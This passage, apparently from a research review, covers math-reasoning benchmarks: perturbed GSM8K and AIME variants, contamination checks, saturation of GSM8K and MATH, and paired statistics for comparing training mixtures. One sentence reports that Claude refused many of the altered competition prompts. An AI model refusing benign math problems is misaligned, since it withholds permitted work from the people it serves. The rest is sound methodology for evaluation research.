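where ρ is the correlation between a model's results on versions of the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 questions are worth about 196. Długosz and colleagues handled this by giving each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original) + difficulty of the template

The value of b then measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. They estimated it 2,000 times for each model, drawing a different random sample of templates each time.

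They also found that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers. To test whether this affected accuracy, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question and included the total in their statistical model. The Khan Academy problem about a class of 60 with a ratio of 9 to 6 has a total of 3.5, and the version with 672 students and a ratio of 17 to 11 has a total of 5.1. The method is the same, but the second version requires dividing 672 by 28 and multiplying 24 by 11. After they allowed for larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they could explain the drop only by learned patterns. All 20 models have open weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

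Rewording produced more consistent drops. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), 11 of 14 models scored significantly lower on rewritten GSM8K questions. The largest Llama 3.1 model lost 4.75%, while Grok 3 lost an insignificant 1.09%. The researchers also filtered the rewritten questions with increasing strictness. With the strictest filter, all 14 models dropped significantly, and these two lost 13% to 14%. Some of the extra loss may have occurred because the questions left after filtering were harder.

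*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to the text of harder competition problems, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The strongest models still performed well, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. But open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The alterations disrupt the formatting of the text, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorised the problem.

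Researchers are also using automated methods to alter test questions. The method in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) extracts the calculation from a word problem, changes the numbers and computes the new answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of alteration, at five levels of severity, to the 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic is based on.

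These tools would be useful for experiments on worked solutions, but few teams have used anything like them. Fujii and colleagues did, and the gain from their rewritten web pages was only 1.7 points smaller on GSM-Plus than on GSM8K, so most of the gain remained when the questions were altered.

Another check is to compare models' scores on older and newer questions. Mahdavi and colleagues built LiveAoPSBench from 3,863 forum problems posted between January and August 2024. Every model they tested did worse on 2024 posts than on 2023 posts, by between 2.4% and 23.6%. They suspect that the models had trained on some of the older problems, although the newer ones may be harder. Recently posted problems aren't always new. Of those posted between May and August 2024, 6.9% shared ten consecutive words with NuminaMath, a large set of competition problems released that July, probably because people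 repost old contest problems.

### GSM8K and MATH in 2026

The strongest models had passed 90% on both benchmarks by January 2025, according to Mahdavi and colleagues. At that level even a large improvement is hard to detect. A training method that halves the error rate of a model scoring 95% adds only 2.5 points, which on MATH-500 is about 12 problems, or roughly two standard errors.

Researchers still use MATH-500 to test smaller models, and *TeamTR* (2026) describes it as common in current test suites. Base models have more room to improve on MATH than on GSM8K. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 90.6% on GSM8K and 59.4% on MATH.

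Developers of stronger models now test them on harder and more recent problems. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a model from the South Korean company SKT on AIME 2026, on the first round of the 2026 Korean olympiad, and on Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that the best models of 2025 could not solve. Dekoninck and colleagues, who stopped using competition problems because of saturation and contamination, publish new research questions every month and retire each edition after three months. They made the questions harder in August 2026, but GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 96.5% of that month's final-answer questions correctly.

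The newer tests are a poor substitute in experiments on worked solutions. A base model with a billion parameters would probably solve almost none of the research questions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so at 10% accuracy the standard error is 5.5 percentage points.

### What a sound comparison needs

The two training mixtures should contain the same number of tokens and differ only in the kind of mathematics. The same published filter should remove test problems from both, including from any model-written text, because a model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its problems. Both models should get the same brief fine-tuning on answer format before testing. At least one test should be unlike the added solutions, and another should contain altered versions of familiar problems, with numbers similar in size to the originals.

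The statistics should use the fact that both models answer the same questions. If model A solves b problems that model B misses, and B solves c that A misses, the gap on n problems and its standard error are

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A solves 100 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that model B misses, and B solves 70 that A misses. A's lead is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.0, so it is probably not due to the choice of test problems. If both models score around 50%, treating their scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. Measuring that requires training each version several times, and most of the experiments on worked solutions used a single run.

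Chen and colleagues' comparison of solutions with general mathematical text meets most of these conditions. The team kept the amount of mathematics the same, filtered out overlapping documents, and checked the effect of answer format. They also tested on Chinese exams from 2023 and 2024 because these were newer than Llama 2. But the exams also have to be newer than the solutions the team added, and outsiders can't check this for the private solutions. The team translated the exam questions into English, so its filter would have missed the same questions in Chinese or in a different translation. Exam questions published after a team finishes collecting its training data would avoid this problem.
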